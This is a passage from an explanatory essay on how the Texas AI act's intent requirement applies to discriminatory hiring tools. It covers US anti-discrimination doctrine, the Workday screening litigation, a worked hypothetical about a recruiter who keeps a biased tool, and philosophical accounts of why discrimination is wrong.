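The act applies to a "person" who develops or deploys a system, not to the system itself. A company breaks the law if it picks a screening tool in order to keep a group out, even if the developer was innocent, and a developer breaks it by building a tool for that purpose, even if the customers don't know. But if a tool learns from old hiring records to reject a group, and nobody wanted it to, there is no violation, even if the tool would pass a behavioural test of intention like the one for the CoinRun agent.

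A neighbouring section forbids using AI with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. The section on discrimination leaves out the word "sole", so a company that wanted both to save money and to exclude a group could presumably violate it.

The act would add little when a bank refuses loans, because a federally insured bank that follows the banking laws automatically complies with it. It also exempts insurers that are subject to separate rules on unfair discrimination.

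Only the state attorney general can sue for a violation. He must first give the company 60 days' notice, and he cannot sue if it fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not.

The attorney general can demand documents after a consumer complains through an official website. Mondaq reports that the website was still not live nearly five months after the act took effect. The Texas Legislature defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and expressly excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Read literally, this definition may leave a rejected job applicant with no right to file the complaint that starts an investigation, even if the website is live.

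No discrimination case under the act appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI in October, but Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* describes claims under consumer-protection and child-safety laws. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, predicted that many companies would face review under the act but few would be punished.

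### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact, which does not. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) illustrates both with criminal records. An employer commits disparate treatment if it rejects Black applicants with a conviction but hires white applicants with a comparable one. An employer that rejects everybody with a conviction may still be liable for disparate impact if the rule excludes a disproportionate number of Black applicants and is not "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

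The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1991, Congress wrote them into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

Disparate treatment requires intent, but not hostility. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. This was true, and the department was not hostile to women, but the Supreme Court still held that the policy was illegal. If the hostile, accurate and mistaken bail judges had been employers using the same cutoffs to hire, all three would have committed disparate treatment. An investigator who can show that a decision-maker deliberately used race does not have to find out why.

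The reason for a rule matters when the rule does not mention the group it affects. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have foreseen the effect on women. The Court drew the same distinction that separates the terror bomber from the strategic bomber. It upheld the law since nobody had shown that legislators chose it because of that effect, rather than merely in spite of it.

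### How courts infer intent

Employers rarely admit to discrimination, so courts usually infer it from circumstances. One common method is to show that the employer treated a comparator better, meaning a similar person outside the plaintiff's group. But two people differ in many ways, and the employer can often attribute the treatment to some other difference between them. A name audit of hiring software avoids that difficulty because it changes only the name on an application.

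Courts also ask whether the employer would have made the same decision if the person had belonged to a different group, a test lawyers call but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would not fire a woman for it, has fired him because of his sex. The employer may think the decision was about sexual orientation, but changing only the employee's sex would have changed the result.

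The but-for test fails when an employer has two reasons that are each sufficient to reject an applicant, such as hostility to Black applicants and a rule against hiring anyone without a driving licence. Under Title VII, a Black applicant without a licence can still win by showing that race was one motivating factor, although the remedies are limited. The federal age discrimination law and Section 1981, an older statute on race and contracts, require but-for causation.

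When there is no direct evidence, courts often use a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that the circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination but does not have to. The employer may be hiding some other reason, such as a personal grudge.

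Statistics can also support an inference of intent. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that a gross disparity in hiring may sometimes be enough on its own to establish an initial case of systematic intentional discrimination. The Texas act appears to rule this out, because it requires some evidence beyond the disparity.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

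In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since shifted towards cases about intent. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicts that the EEOC will keep pursuing disparate treatment in background checks, while people with disparate-impact complaints receive a letter allowing them to sue on their own.

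In October 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw most of its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explains that employers use these guidelines to work out whether a test has an unequal effect and whether they can justify it. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional to the extent that they allowed liability for unequal effects alone, known as disparate-impact liability. That opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII itself establishes disparate-impact liability, so private claims would survive the withdrawal of the guidelines.

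A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep data for analyzing hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. This could also weaken cases about intent, because statistics help courts decide whether an employer's stated reason is believable.

Texas law still allows some claims without proof of intent. Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* reproduces the state's Labor Code, which makes an employer liable if a practice causes a disparate impact and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The complainant normally has to identify the practice responsible. FindLaw's *Texas Labor Code* includes an exception for decision-making processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, which could matter when nobody can tell which part of an AI model caused the disparity.

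### Workday and the limits of knowledge

The best-known American case about AI hiring tools has already tested whether knowing about a disparity amounts to intending it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

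In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue. So many rejections, some at odd hours, made it plausible that software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, and awareness is not enough under the precedents of the region's federal appeals court. She said he could ask to restore those claims if Workday's internal records revealed an intent to discriminate.

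At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor who sells a tool that secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent when it takes over rejecting candidates. The Texas act closes the same gap more directly by naming developers as well as deployers.

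In September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had affected. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that the applicants are relying on disparate impact and so may not need to prove intent. In November, Workday asked her to refuse and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the case over age discrimination. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), the company argues that every customer sets up the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions. Lin will hear arguments about the proposed class in March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

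### A screening tool with a known gap

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply to a company in Texas, and its AI screening tool passes 300 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black applicants. If the tool were equally likely to pass members of both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The Black applicants' pass rate is two-thirds of the white applicants' rate, and the 1978 guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The head of recruitment reads these figures in a report and keeps using the tool.

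Under the Labor Code, the company would have to show that the tool's criteria are job-related and necessary. If it could not, it would be liable regardless of what the head of recruitment intended.

Under the AI act, the gap alone is not enough to show intent to discriminate. Adding her knowledge of the gap is probably not enough either, since she may have kept the tool because it saves money. The ruling on awareness in Mobley's case does not bind Texas courts, but it follows the same reasoning as *Feeney*.

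Suppose the vendor then tells her that most of the gap comes from a penalty for breaks in employment. Removing it would shrink the gap from 10 points to 2, and the people hired would be just as good. If removing it is free and she refuses, saving money no longer explains her decision. She might still distrust the vendor or be too busy to deal with it, so one refusal would not prove that she intends to discriminate. If removing the penalty would mean hiring noticeably worse staff, her refusal would show almost nothing about her attitude to Black applicants.

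An investigator could also ask what she would have done if the groups had been reversed. Perhaps she had dropped an earlier tool as soon as she learned that it disadvantaged white applicants by 10 points. The legal scholar Paul Brest described this attitude in 1976 as racially selective indifference. She tolerates a harm to Black applicants that she would not tolerate for white applicants, even though she doesn't want Black applicants to fail. A court that applied the but-for test to her decision to keep the tool might well find intent, because she would have decided differently if the races had been swapped, but a court that asked whether she wanted the gap would find none.

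The strongest evidence would come from how she planned, as with the bombers. Her emails might show that she asked for the penalty after learning whom it would exclude, and asked for another criterion when the gap narrowed.

A name audit could show that the tool passes applications with white names and rejects the same applications with Black names, which would mean it is applying something close to a racial rule. Until the head of recruitment sees the audit, that pattern is not evidence of her intentions. If she keeps the tool afterwards, she is knowingly applying the rule, and *Manhart* suggests that a court need not find any hostility. However, the city department in *Manhart* wrote its own pension rule, and a court might treat a pattern learned by software differently.

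She might also overrule the tool. If she advances 40 of 100 white applicants just below the cutoff, but only 10 of 100 Black applicants with equally good files, this is strong evidence of disparate treatment under Title VII. It is weaker evidence under the Texas act, which prohibits deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate. She may have deployed it for ordinary reasons and discriminated only when she overruled it.

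If knowing about gaps counted heavily against companies, they would have a reason not to measure them. The Texas act reduces this incentive by protecting a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing. But the defence fits poorly with a rule that requires intent, since someone who set out to discriminate does not need a test to discover it.

### Judging conduct instead of intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a different approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI systems don't have intentions the way people do, so a law that depends on intent may let the people who use AI escape liability. For example, a company might replace a prejudiced recruiter with a tool trained on his past decisions. The tool could go on rejecting the same kinds of people, but the company would no longer employ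 the recruiter whose intent would have made it liable.

Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, which judge conduct without asking what anyone was thinking. A court could presume that those responsible for a system intend its reasonably foreseeable consequences, require them to take reasonable care, or make them pay for harm even when they were careful. They apply these standards to the people and organisations behind a system, and compare the system to an agent acting on their behalf.

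The head of recruitment's motives would then matter much less. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court would ask whether the company tested the tool, how it responded to the report, and whether it should have accepted the vendor's free improvement. An investigator can answer these questions from records and experiments. Disparate-impact law already works similarly, because it requires an employer to justify a practice that causes a gap, whatever the reason for adopting it.

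But somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. A 2-point gap might be acceptable if closing it would make the tool much less accurate, but there is no neutral way to weigh accuracy against equality. An intent standard lets a legislature avoid that choice. It also gives companies more certainty, since an honest employer can be fairly confident that it is not trying to exclude anyone but may not know whether a court will consider its testing adequate. If strict rules made companies abandon AI tools, applicants might face more biased human recruiters.

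Liability for unequal results can also encourage employers to use race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. A company that secretly raised Black applicants' scores to close a gap could face the same objection. The company could more easily defend changing the tool before anyone applies so that it no longer penalizes any applicant for breaks in employment.

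Objective standards can also fail to distinguish carelessness from malice. A manager who chose a filter to exclude a group could still pass an objective test if the filter is job-related and has no better alternative. A legislature can reduce this problem by combining objective and intent-based rules, as Title VII does. It allows liability for disparate impact but reserves punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

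### What makes discrimination wrong?

The choice between these standards depends partly on why discrimination is wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. Larry Alexander argued in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* (1992) that discrimination is wrong in itself when it comes from a judgement that some people have less moral worth than others. On his account, an employer who uses an accurate stereotype without making that judgement may still act wrongly, but only because of the consequences.

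Benjamin Eidelson's theory, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), also concerns the discriminator's attitudes but covers more cases. He holds that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect, for example by giving too little weight to other people's interests or failing to treat them as individuals. The head of recruitment who would have protected white applicants from the same gap seems to show such disrespect, although she never tried to exclude anybody. A law that punishes only people who aim to exclude can therefore be too narrow even for someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's attitudes.

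In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as inferior. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means given history and social status, not on what the decision-maker intended. Rejecting graduates of historically Black colleges could be demeaning even if the employer only wanted to save time. Rejecting people whose surnames begin with M would be unfair and arbitrary, but it would not usually demean them.

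One difficulty for this view is that an applicant may never learn why an AI tool rejected her, so it is unclear to whom the rejection expresses anything. Hellman can answer that an act may be demeaning even if no one feels demeaned, just as an insult is still an insult if its target does not hear it. This answer is harder to apply to a tool that combines hundreds of details in a pattern no person has interpreted. Such a pattern may have no social meaning, even if it excludes as many Black applicants as a rule about colleges would.

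Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. This view fits disparate-impact law well. On this view, if the tool and the prejudiced recruiter reject the same applicants, with the same effects on their lives, motive alone doesn't make one set of rejections worse. But someone still has to choose a baseline for measuring the harm.

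The hardest case for the harm account is hostile discrimination that leaves the victim better off. Suppose an employer rejects a woman because she is Black, and that afternoon she finds a better job that she would otherwise have missed. Most people would say that the employer still wronged her. A defender of the harm account can reply that the rejection reveals the employer's bad character without wronging her, much as Scanlon says of the terror bomber's aim. Alexander and Eidelson can answer more simply that the employer's attitude wronged her, whatever happened next.

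A legislator could accept either theory and still reject the legal standard that seems to match it. Someone who thinks contempt makes discrimination wrong might support disparate-impact claims, because contempt is easy to hide and an unexplained gap in outcomes is often the only evidence of it. Someone concerned only with harm might prefer to require intent if disparate-impact liability would push employers toward methods that harm applicants more.
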